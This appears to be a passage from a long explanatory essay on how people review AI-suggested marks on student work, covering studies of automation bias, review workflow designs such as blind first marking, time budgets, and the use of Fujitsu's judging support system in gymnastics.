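In the harsh version, the path through perceived ability was 0.218, or about 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The path through responsibility was 0.143, almost half of it. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each path separately and the ratings overlap. The other three paths were not distinguishable from zero. In the lenient version, all five paths had the opposite sign. The researchers infer that teachers corrected a lenient mark more firmly when they thought less of the algorithm, although the total effect in that version was close to zero.

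This is weak evidence about what went on in the teachers' minds. They rated the grader after entering their own mark. This order kept the questions from influencing the mark but, as Silicon Canals observes, teachers who had just let a mark stand had a reason to rate its source well. Something the researchers did not measure could also have affected both the decision and the rating.

Goulas and colleagues interpret the ability path as showing that the algorithm label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, which then led them to leave the harsh mark alone. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human grader's in both versions, though by less in the harsh one. If the label lowered the rating, the path can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader's ability lower had larger gaps, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine.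 The experiment gives good evidence that the label changed marks in the harsh version, but not good evidence of why it did.

### Errors that are easy or hard to see

Goulas and colleagues chose the checklist because it made the right mark easy to find, so a wrong final mark would reflect reluctance to overrule the source rather than difficulty in marking. In ordinary marking, the reviewer may not notice the error.

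Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several kinds of error with 2,784 online workers. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, the researchers showed a figure that they attributed to AI and asked the worker whether it was correct. They had in fact written all the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

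| Error in the suggestion | Share of errors that workers caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules for the task | 31% |

The rules were on every screen, but workers needed some understanding to apply them. On another table, the suggestion was correct, but workers needed to know about two methods of reporting emissions to see why, and only 21% accepted it. People who don't understand the criteria well can let wrong marks stand and also change correct ones.

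Overall accuracy on the last seven tables was between 66% and 68%. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a worker who called every suggestion incorrect would have scored 57%. Reviewing a mark is likely to follow the same pattern. A reviewer can easily catch a wrong total or an answer that the software matched to the wrong question. An error in judging how well an essay meets a criterion is more like the rule-breaking figure, because the reviewer has to apply the criterion to the essay before they can notice the error.

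Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Greek teachers had an easy task and still gave marks far from the fair one. The two experiments also measured different things. Beck and colleagues asked whether a figure was right or wrong, so reviewers could not partly correct it. A Greek teacher could notice that a mark of 5 was too low and still raise it only to 6 or 7.

### Other information about the case

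*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did resist wrong scores. The workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

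A technical fault then caused the system to miscalculate some scores, and the workers carried on without knowing. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers had picked the right ones.

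The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given that label by mistake. So they overrode some of the wrong labels, even though this took a supervisor's approval. Some of the mislabelled cases they investigated may have needed investigating for other reasons. For overestimated scores below the highest range, the researchers found no clear sign that workers had compensated.

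The workers could make these corrections without detecting the fault, because they had heard the call and could look up the records the software used, which often held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They add that the workers had learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, and question whether later recruits would do as well. They suggest that showing the score without an explanation may also have helped, because workers given a summary of the case might have trusted it and stopped looking at the records.

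GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes how workers using the same tool used this information. They looked at parents' records to piece together the situation rather than counting every entry against the family. One worker discounted a ten-year-old prison sentence because it had no bearing on the present. The workers' decisions reduced racial disparities in the tool's output, mostly unintentionally.

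Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If teachers did the same, a very low suggested mark would influence them more than a middling one. The Greek experiment used only a 5, so it did not test this. Goulas and colleagues suggest varying the number in future work.

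A teacher who reviews coursework is in a similar position to the call workers. She has the student's earlier essays and remembers what the class covered, so she may judge the work independently of the software. An examiner reviewing an anonymous script has only that script. If the screen shows just the suggested mark and the software's reasons for it, the examiner has no independent information unless they read the script.

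### Effort, time and reward

Reviewers may also let an error stand because correcting it takes work. Beck and colleagues asked half of their workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the others did, but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but no different once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra step therefore lowered d without making decisions less accurate overall.

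This matters for software that lets a reviewer accept a mark with one click but requires a new score and a written reason to override it. Such a rule might deter careless changes, but it is likely to harm students more than it helps them where the machine's errors are serious and reviewers rarely change a correct mark to a wrong one.

In the same experiment, offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the workers could earn £0.75 on top of their basic pay of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Paying reviewers for accuracy also won't teach them a marking criterion they don't understand.

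The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is less clear. Collins describes an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with a recommendation from a statistical model. The researchers had reversed some of the recommendations. Workers who had 25 seconds for each student were more likely to reject a reversed recommendation than those who had less time, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. In the study by Beck and colleagues, time spent on the whole task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy before the researchers controlled for other characteristics. With those controls, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

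Neither these online workers nor the Greek teachers had to answer to the person affected. The teachers' marks had no consequences, and half the teachers finished the survey in 7.2 minutes or less. The call workers were deciding about real children, and a supervisor examined some of their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on the machine. Real marking involves more responsibility than a survey but also more scripts and more fatigue, so markers could check the machine's marks either better or worse than people did in these experiments.

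### Graders with real essays

Few experiments have followed people reviewing machine marks on work that counts. The closest is the randomised trial at the University of Michigan in which a tool, FeedbackWriter, suggested comments on economics essays. The trial's report, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), focuses on how the comments affected students' revisions, but the tool also assessed the essays against the rubric. The teaching assistants agreed with 88% of those assessments, according to the university.

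We can't tell from this figure alone how well the assistants checked. Suppose they never changed a correct judgement. They would agree with 88% of the tool's judgements if it was right 85% of the time and they corrected four-fifths of its errors, but also if it was right 70% of the time and they corrected two-fifths of its errors. In the first case, 3% of the final judgements would be wrong, and in the second 18%. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which of the tool's judgements are wrong before the assistants review them.

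*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a registered study that comes closer to ordinary marking. It is designed to record the marks teachers give to student scripts, their confidence and their use of an AI tool. The registration lists the experiment as running from January to July 2026.

### When it is reasonable to follow the machine

Collins objects to calling all of this bias. Rastogi and colleagues told workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that confirmed it, but the model was much less accurate on the main task. It is not irrational to follow advice that one has good reason to think accurate, even when it turns out to be wrong. In the second experiment in the same paper, workers with the model's help did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong and better when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

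The argument applies to marking because a reviewer's own mark is uncertain too. If the reviewer's errors and the machine's are independent and neither marks too high or too low on average, the most accurate combination gives the machine's mark a weight of

w = (variance of reviewer's errors) / (variance of reviewer's errors + variance of machine's errors)

If both have errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks, then w = 0.5, and the combined mark's errors have a standard deviation of about 3.5. A reviewer who moved halfway towards every suggested mark would improve the marks on average.

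But a weight for the machine's mark that suits the average script works badly when the machine makes an unusually large error. Suppose an original essay deserves 72 and the machine gives it 56. A reviewer who judges it correctly but then moves halfway towards the machine's mark will award 64, and the student will miss a First. To avoid this, the reviewer would need to recognise that the machine's mark deserves little weight on this script. They would also need a mark of their own to combine with it, which they can ensure by recording one before they see the machine's.

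The argument doesn't excuse the Greek teachers, because they could work out the fair mark from the list of correct and incorrect answers. A reviewer who can be nearly certain of the right mark should give the suggested one almost no weight.

Collins thinks people more often follow good models too little than too much. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which some people could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. In one group the adjustments made no overall difference, and in another they made the forecasts worse. He also cites a review of 106 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. These findings are a further reason to measure how often reviewers change correct marks to wrong ones. They are weaker support for leaving marks to the machine,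 because an essay mark, unlike a forecast, cannot be checked against a later outcome.

### Whether distrust of AI protects students

Beck and colleagues found some support for the plausible idea that sceptical reviewers catch more of a machine's errors. A week before the task, they asked part of their sample about attitudes to AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes were more accurate and let fewer wrong suggestions through. This held when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

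The link is a correlation, since nobody can assign attitudes at random, and it is based on only the 1,230 of 2,784 workers who had answered the attitude questions. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions. That did little harm in this experiment because more than half of the suggestions in the main task were wrong. A scoring program that an institution has tested should make far fewer errors, and the harm from rejecting correct marks could then outweigh the benefit of rejecting wrong ones. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

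| Reviewer | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks spoiled | Accuracy if 4 in 7 marks are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 65% | 25% | 69% | 74% |
| Enthusiast | 55% | 15% | 68% | 82% |

The sceptic does slightly better in the first situation and clearly worse in the second. General distrust makes a reviewer more willing to change any mark, but students need a reviewer who can tell which marks to change.

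The Greek teachers were also unenthusiastic about automated marking. On the survey's scale from −5 to 5, their average answer was 0.03 on whether AI can mark fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it do so, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. They also rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague and expressed less trust in it, so the title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is misleading. Nevertheless, they left harsh marks further from the fair mark when the algorithm had supposedly set them than when the colleague had.

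The teachers' doubts as a group clearly did not prevent the problem. But Goulas and colleagues asked about these attitudes only after the marking and report only averages, so the published results do not show whether the more doubtful teachers corrected more. The closest evidence is about confidence with technology, which is not the same as trust in AI. The label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.486 points) and no significant effect among the rest. The pattern was similar for teachers under 51 (0.463) and for those with a postgraduate degree (0.442).

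Monash University describes these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's wording is more cautious, because some of the confidence intervals overlap. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about the same size in both. This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers by age or qualifications, but schools also have no reason to assume that their most technically confident staff will be the best at checking the machine's marks.

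About three-quarters of the Greek teachers' written comments that expressed doubts about AI concerned its inability to take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness or an abusive home, rather than its accuracy. A teacher can firmly object to automated marking on those grounds and still assume that the machine has counted the correct answers properly. Reviewers change a mark only when they suspect that it is wrong, for example that a particular 5 should be an 8.

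## Arranging the review so that the person judges the work

Whether a reviewer notices a wrong mark depends partly on what the institution has them read, in what order, and what they must do before the mark goes out. Researchers have tested few of these choices on marking itself, so designers often have to rely on experiments from other fields.

### Jisc's pilots in UK colleges and universities

In 2025 Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities, began a year-long trial of AI in marking and feedback. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that educators and students from 38 institutions took part, using tools from Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand of the trial used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jisc set few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

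Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that participants found it hard to keep examining the AI's feedback critically. The feedback looked like a complete evaluation, which could steer educators' judgement. There was also a risk that they would only glance at the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc does not blame this only on a lack of diligence. Institutions were using the tools to reduce workload, and a teacher who checks everything carefully loses much of the time saved.

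Parallel marking, which Jisc also calls dual marking, helped. The educator reads the work and notes its overall effectiveness and most notable features before seeing the AI's feedback. The AI compares the work with the marking criteria and drafts detailed comments, and the educator can then feed their notes into a second draft. This may save little time, however. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Jisc's Tom Moule suggests the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort.

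Jisc collected these findings through group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. They are good evidence that staff found review difficult, but they do not show how many wrong marks staff let through or how many more they would have caught with parallel marking. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) recommends that institutions begin with formative assessment and keep human oversight there too, because misleading feedback can harm learning even when no mark depends on it.

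### Marking before seeing the machine's mark

A teacher who has only made notes can still be drawn towards the software's mark, because notes such as "good sources, weak ending" fit a 66 as well as a 58. Blind first marking is a stronger safeguard because the reviewer must record their own mark before seeing the software's. If the software keeps that first mark, the institution can later see how far reviewers changed their marks and in which direction.

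In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), one examiner marked 35 handwritten exam papers, identified only by code numbers, before looking at any marks from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. The examiner wrote the marks for each question on paper, copied them into a spreadsheet, and compared them with the AI's only when both sets were final. The study aimed to compare the examiner and the AI fairly, so it did not test whether seeing the AI's marks first would have changed the examiner's marking.

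The best evidence that order matters comes from outside marking. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how AI summaries of user reviews affect people's opinions. The summaries influenced people most when they were negative and when people saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing the summary. Reading a student's essay before seeing the machine's mark might protect a reviewer in the same way, though forming an opinion from reviews is much easier than marking an essay.

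Confidence in one's first answer also seems to matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a reasoning problem, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. The researchers looked at 206 cases in which the two answers differed. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone who would otherwise switch half the time, that reduces the chance to

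0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 37%

The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. The link also held after they allowed for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people may have kept wrong answers as well as correct ones. A reviewer who misjudges an essay on first reading may dismiss a more accurate mark from the machine. An institution can guard against this by sending the essay to another marker when the two marks differ widely, as in double marking.

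*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used a similar order for comments. It involved 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on a machine learning course where written feedback was optional. After an assistant had marked an answer, software randomly showed either a draft comment or nothing. The assistants gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft. They also spent about 10.6 seconds longer in the feedback stage, so the drafts saved no time.

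Because the draft appeared after the mark, it could not have influenced the assistant's initial judgement. The researchers did not compare this with showing the draft first, so the effect of the order on marks is untested. But the arrangement suits a department that wants to give its students more comments and is content with how its staff mark.

### Who writes and approves the rubric

A reviewer who checks marks against a poor rubric may approve the wrong mark for every student. Software can also draft the rubric, and teachers seem fairly willing to use its drafts. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 19 teachers in Washington State used an AI platform in 33 classrooms. Of the 13 who returned surveys, over 60% could use the AI's rubrics, mostly after minor changes, and about a quarter did not try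 them. None reported making major changes.

The survey does not show whether these rubrics were good, and the pilot did not compare them with rubrics that teachers wrote from scratch. A teacher may make only minor changes because the draft is sound, or because a finished draft discourages them from asking what they wanted to measure. To avoid the latter, a teacher could list the qualities that matter before opening the draft, which is the same precaution as blind first marking.

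The wording of the grading key, the step-by-step list of what earns points, needs testing as well. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) reports that the key was the part of the system most sensitive to how the model interpreted it. An early key gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly" in a problem about limits, and the model gave credit for any factorisation in the answer, even one that didn't help solve the problem. The researchers then split solutions into small steps worth 2 or 3 points each, listed acceptable alternative methods, and removed vague phrases such as "partial credit".

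People can also mark by unwritten rules. On one question, two graders both required a step that the key did not mention, and their agreement with the model was unusually low. A reviewer who overrides the machine in such a case may be applying the standard the course intended, but the remedy is to correct the key and re-mark everyone's answers, because overriding marks one at a time would hold students to different standards.

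Participants in the Jisc pilots also reported that AI tools worked better with clear written criteria, according to FE News. OpRaise, however, found no gain in accuracy when it gave models the full rubrics for university essays. The results may differ because some criteria leave more to judgement than others. A marker applying "shows critical insight", unlike one applying "applies the chain rule", must still decide what counts as insight.

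### A number on the screen or passages from the work

Software can help a reviewer find evidence without proposing a mark. The University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* highlights passages of a student's answer that may relate to the rubric, using a different colour for each rubric item. It doesn't indicate whether a passage meets the criterion, and it never shows an AI grade. The lecturer approves the rubric beforehand and gives the marks. Afterwards, the software flags answers whose marks differ from those of similar answers, so that someone can look again.

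The Zurich developers chose this design to keep AI bias out of the marking, but their page describes no experiment testing whether it does. University of Zurich's *Biases* (2024), a page from the same project, says anchoring could affect marking but gives no evidence that it occurs there.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes FeedbackWriter, the tool used in the University of Michigan trial. It highlights the sentences relevant to each rubric item and displays its judgement and suggested comment with them. The boxes for the score and the final comment stay empty until the teaching assistant fills them in. In an earlier study, five experienced assistants spent much of their time searching essays for the relevant sentences, so highlighting may save time. The trial did not isolate the effect of the highlighting or the empty boxes.

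Highlighting evidence may not protect reviewers from the machine's errors if its verdict appears beside that evidence. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring, some with labels suggested by an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its labels made more errors than people who saw none, even if it also highlighted passages or gave its reasoning. With a label alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and online workers on about 76%.

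These results support showing the reviewer passages and withholding the verdict, at least until the reviewer has recorded a mark. But none of these studies compared the two screens on the same essays. Even without a verdict, highlighting could mislead, since a reviewer may skip an unhighlighted paragraph where a student makes an unexpected point. The reviewer should therefore read the plain text once before turning on the highlighting.

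### One-click acceptance and written reasons

The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggested that reviewers may let more errors stand when overriding a mark takes more work than accepting it. FeedbackWriter's empty boxes reduce this difference in effort because the assistant has to enter a score either way. But an assistant can still copy the machine's judgements into the boxes without reading the essay.

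It would be fairer to require a short reason whether the reviewer keeps the machine's mark or changes it. The reviewer could point to the passage that best supports the final mark. This would also give the student something to discuss and make it a little harder to approve a mark without judging the essay. At 30 seconds per essay, it would add an hour to a batch of 120.

In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) had assessors explain their reasoning when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers suggest that assessors should also record why they accept a change of level that the AI proposes, and check at least one cited excerpt for each criterion, but they did not test either suggestion. Requiring a reason may improve judgements, or assessors may write the same stock sentence for every script. An institution should therefore compare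 reviews with and without the requirement, using scripts whose correct marks it already knows.

### Who signs the feedback

Steven Swanson, who teaches engineering, built an AI marking tool after two days of field trips left him with about 450 assignments to mark. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a feature that could send a grade and comment to a student without Swanson seeing them. One student told him that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo the work. The comment was accurate, but Swanson had not written or read it.

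He removed the feature in April 2026. The tool still drafts every grade and comment, but now shows them on a dashboard where he can edit, reject or return them. He argues that a reviewer must check the work against the rubric and take responsibility for the result. A dashboard cannot guarantee this, because a hurried teacher could still return a whole class's drafts unread. His account also covers only one teacher's experience with his own product.

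One teacher in the Washington pilot asked her students whether AI could grade all their work. They all said no, because they wanted her to read it and notice their jokes and emotions, though she thought the AI's feedback was better than her own. Tian and colleagues report that another teacher pasted the AI's comments into a chatbot and asked for a paragraph "in teacher voice". A student who received that paragraph could easily think the opinion in it was the teacher's own.

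Teachers in the pilot trusted the comments more than the scores. In the survey, 57% found the feedback clear and useful, but 42% did not, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. The software marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same assignment. One class was confused to receive warm comments with low scores and asked the teacher what the grade meant. A teacher who signs such feedback has to check both the comment and the mark against the student's work and make them agree.

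The signature should describe how the work was marked. "Drafted by AI; I read your essay and decided the mark" is honest only if the teacher did both. Swanson recommends telling students that AI drafts the comments and grades and the teacher reviews them, instead of saying that the school "may" use AI. No study reviewed here tested whether such a statement makes teachers more careful, and Muellauer's students in Austria still felt that their work had not been read after she explained her method.

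### Time saved in a mathematics course

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues combined many of these choices in one system for two undergraduate mathematics courses in Brussels. Students took six ten-minute tests on paper, each with two exercises. Together, the tests could raise a final grade by up to one point out of 20. GPT-5.1 marked every answer five times, using a worked solution and a grading key. The software suggested the highest of the five scores, to avoid marking students too low. A person then saw the answer, all five scores, the model's reasoning and any warning of inconsistency, and accepted or overruled the suggested mark.

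Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without the AI's help, in varying order. Marking with the AI took 23.3% less time on average (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 40.5%), though the paper's introduction gives a saving of about 16%. In two of the 12 comparisons marking took longer with the AI, and in both the grader had used the AI workflow first. The researchers timed only the marking, so the saving does not account for time spent writing and refining the keys.

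When graders could see the model's suggested mark before deciding, the typical gap between marks shrank but the average gap stayed about the same. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues consider this consistent with anchoring, in which graders are drawn towards the score they have seen, but they also count closer agreement with the model as a gain in consistency. That gain is hard to interpret, because anchoring would also bring graders closer to the model's score.

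The blind marking is more informative than the AI-assisted marking. Graders who had not seen the model's scores differed from it about as much as they differed from each other, with a median gap of one point out of ten, which suggests that the model's marks were usually reasonable. In the AI-assisted marking, graders differed from the model by much more than this on about 3% of answers, so they did overrule some serious errors, but any errors they accepted would appear in the data as agreement.

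The researchers also tried to use disagreement among the five runs to find wrong marks, but no threshold separated real errors from harmless variation, so they kept human review for every answer.

### AI as a third reader

Ersozlu and colleagues report a far larger saving on much longer work. At an Australian university, trainee teachers submit portfolios of lesson plans, teaching materials, samples of pupils' work and reflections. Six assessors marked one portfolio in the usual way and then another with a tool built on GPT-4, which matched the portfolio to the criteria, quoted excerpts and drafted feedback. The researchers call the tool a "third eye" because assessors can discuss differences between its results and their own when they compare judgements.

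| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average marking time | 79 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| Standards addressed, out of 7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Share of feedback citing evidence | 33% | 78% |

These differences are not reliable estimates of the tool's effect. The two portfolios differed, and every assessor used the AI second, after 90 minutes of practice on the task. The times with AI were also approximate. Ersozlu and colleagues treat the study as a pilot and make no causal claim.

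The protocol asked assessors to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. They normally spend three or four hours on a portfolio, but with AI they spent an average of 13 minutes, which leaves little time to read the whole submission independently. The feedback may be more complete because the AI covered the criteria rather than because assessors paid closer attention.

The disagreements may be the more useful result. The AI and the assessors disagreed on 15% of the judgements the researchers compared, and in another 7% the AI found evidence the assessors had not mentioned. Discussing these cases led assessors to return to the portfolio and explain what they counted as sufficient evidence. They also warned that a fluent draft could hide weak support for a borderline judgement. Using AI this way can improve a review even when it saves no time.

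### A time budget for 120 essays

A simple calculation shows whether a planned review leaves time to read the work. Suppose a department has 120 essays of 1,500 words each, and its markers read 250 words a minute. Then

reading time = (120 × 1,500) / (250 × 60) = 12 hours

A reviewer who finishes in four hours has had two minutes for each essay, enough to read 500 of its 1,500 words. They cannot have read every essay in full, even if the log records an approval for each one. A full reading of all the essays would take 12 hours, so if ordinary marking takes 20, the review can save at most eight, and only if the reviewer does nothing but read.

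A more realistic budget includes those other steps. The figures below are also invented.

| Minutes per essay | Ordinary marking | Blind first marking, then AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Read the essay | 6 | 6 |
| Decide and record a mark | 1 | 1 |
| Write comments | 3 | 0 |
| Compare marks, check and edit AI comments | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 8.5 |
| Hours for 120 essays | 20 | 17 |

The department saves three hours, or 15%. If the AI writes 750 words about each essay, reading them takes three minutes instead of 1.5 and the saving disappears. Limiting the length of the AI's comments may therefore save more time than speeding up the approval screen.

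A department with only four hours can give 28 of the 120 essays this full treatment. It should choose the 28 by sampling or escalation, and it would have to release the other 92 without a full human reading. That may be acceptable for a formative exercise, but describing it as a review of all 120 essays would mislead students.

### Whether review can keep both the saving and the judgement

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds consider this conflict unavoidable for much of the work that general-purpose AI does. Their preprint about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), compares general-purpose AI with older tools built for one task. Such a tool might produce a risk score, and an officer would then add information about the case that the tool lacked. The officer did not need to repeat the tool's calculation.

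A language model that summarises evidence or writes an assessment does the analyst's work. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer who can do this makes the system redundant, while one who cannot would have to repeat the work to check it. The system therefore saves effort only to the extent that the reviewer checks less.

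For essays, much of their argument holds, because reading the essay and weighing its merits takes up most of a marker's time, and a reviewer who skips this cannot judge the suggested mark. But calling the AI "redundant" goes too far. It can still write up comments after the person has judged the essay, or notice something the person missed. Teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter said it helped them find errors they had overlooked. The person can still read the essay when using the AI in these ways, though this saves less time than skipping the reading would.

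One reply to the objection is that it does not apply to narrow, structured tasks, because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives an example from law. A default judgment is a court's decision against someone who has not responded to a claim, and the reviewer must check that the case meets a list of requirements. Reviewers using an AI assistant relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers using the AI did better than the AI alone on most requirements.

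Relins and Birks would not accept that giving an AI a list of requirements makes it narrow. They write that the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper", because a general model may fail in ways that nobody has measured. On this view, GPT-5.1 with a mathematics grading key is still general-purpose AI. Graide is closer to their idea of a narrow tool. According to Jisc, Graide uses no large language model and suggests comments by matching a student's work to similar work that the same educator has already commented on. The educator then checks whether the suggestion reflects their own earlier judgement.

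The objection combines two problems that a marking institution can treat separately. First, nobody may know how often the model fails, but an institution can reduce this uncertainty by testing the model on its own scripts. Second, checking may take as long as marking. Whether it does depends mainly on the task. A grader with a worked solution can quickly see that a derivative is wrong, whichever program marked it. The reply therefore holds for some mathematics questions, though the measured saving there was only about a quarter of the marking time.

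An essay exam could gain the same advantage if its designers replaced broad judgements with twenty yes-or-no criteria, because reviewers could then check each suggested mark faster. But the exam would measure something different, since a student can meet all twenty criteria with an incoherent argument.

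## Judged sport: machine measurement and human scores

Essay-marking software usually proposes a score, which a person may then check. Gymnastics began with the reverse arrangement, in which judges score the routine and senior officials can consult software when a score is in doubt. Officials' access to the software has grown since 2019. After the world championships in Rotterdam in October 2026, several gymnasts complained that the software had lowered their scores, although human judges were still responsible for every score.

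### How gymnastics judges reach a score

The International Gymnastics Federation, known by its French initials FIG and now also as World Gymnastics, publishes a rulebook called the *Code of Points*. The 2022–2024 edition divided judging between a D-panel, which judges difficulty, and an E-panel, which judges execution. The current edition keeps this division.

The D-panel identifies each element and adds up the values. On most apparatus, an element rated A is worth 0.1, a B is worth 0.2, and so on, with extra points for certain combinations and for meeting requirements on what a routine contains. On vault, each type of vault has a single value in a table. The E-panel starts from 10 and takes off 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for faults such as bent knees, and a full point for a fall. The total is

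score = difficulty + execution + bonuses − penalties

For example, the Olympic champion Carlos Yulo of the Philippines scored 5.800 + 7.633 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 13.233 in the men's floor final in Rotterdam, according to SunStar's *Yulo finishes 7th in vault, misses second medal chance*.

A mistake of a tenth in the difficulty score can decide a medal. At the 2004 Olympics, judges gave Yang Tae-young's parallel bars routine a start value 0.1 too low, and he finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner. In Rotterdam, Kaylia Nemour of Algeria and Zhang Qingying of China tied on 14.566 in the beam final, and Nemour won gold because her execution score was two tenths higher (Nemzeti Sport, *Torna-vb*, 2026). If the difficulty panel had given either gymnast another tenth, she would have won outright.

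### From camera images to a named element

World Gymnastics and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu have been developing the Judging Support System (JSS) since 2017. Government Technology traces the idea to 2015, when Morinari Watanabe, then head of the Japanese gymnastics association, joked to a Fujitsu manager that robots would soon do the judging. Watanabe is now president of World Gymnastics.

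JSS measures joint angles from film, as in the earlier example of the split leap. It uses four cameras, according to OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026), and eight for floor exercise because the gymnast covers more ground. A neural network locates the joints, and the software connects them into a digital skeleton. Besides the width of a split, it calculates the angles at the hips and knees and the body's position relative to the apparatus. The hip angle is the angle between the line from hip to shoulder and the line from hip to knee. It is 180° when the body is straight and gets smaller as the gymnast bends forward.

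The system names the element using rules that programmers wrote from the Code of Points. It breaks the movement into basic motions and looks for the combination that makes up a known element. World Gymnastics' *AI Description* stresses that this involves no generative AI. An official can therefore trace a decision to a specific angle and rule. The analysis takes 10 to 15 seconds, according to EssentiallySports' *World Gymnastics President Makes Alarming AI Statement*, which summarises an article in The Athletic.

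Rules of this kind cover only elements that somebody has already defined. FIG's *Newsletter* of February 2026 lists six new elements that gymnasts introduced in 2025 in women's events alone, including Zhang Yihan's release move on the uneven bars, which is worth 0.7. People had to decide what each element was worth before any program could recognise it.

The measurements also contain errors. A comparison with laboratory motion-capture equipment, on split leaps by nine female college gymnasts, found that JSS overestimated the widest split by an average of 1.1°. This small error can matter near a limit. If a rule required 160° and a gymnast reached 159.5°, an error of that size would give a reading of 160.6° and the leap would pass. The comparison covered only splits, so the error for hips may be larger or smaller, and errors on individual leaps may be larger than the average. Researchers have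 also warned that such systems may measure some bodies less accurately than others. Fujitsu replies that its data include gymnasts with different physiques, skin tones and clothing. In 2019, according to NDTV, organisers asked all 527 athletes at the world championships to consent to laser scans of their bodies to make the system more accurate.

Rick McCharles, a coach who edits a gymnastics news site, writes in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that the software also cannot analyse curved lines of the body. OA Sport, however, lists the arch of the trunk among the software's measurements. Both could be right if the software estimates the arch from a few straight segments, in which case it might record a rounded lower back as a bend at the hips.

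### Who could consult the system, from 2019 to 2026

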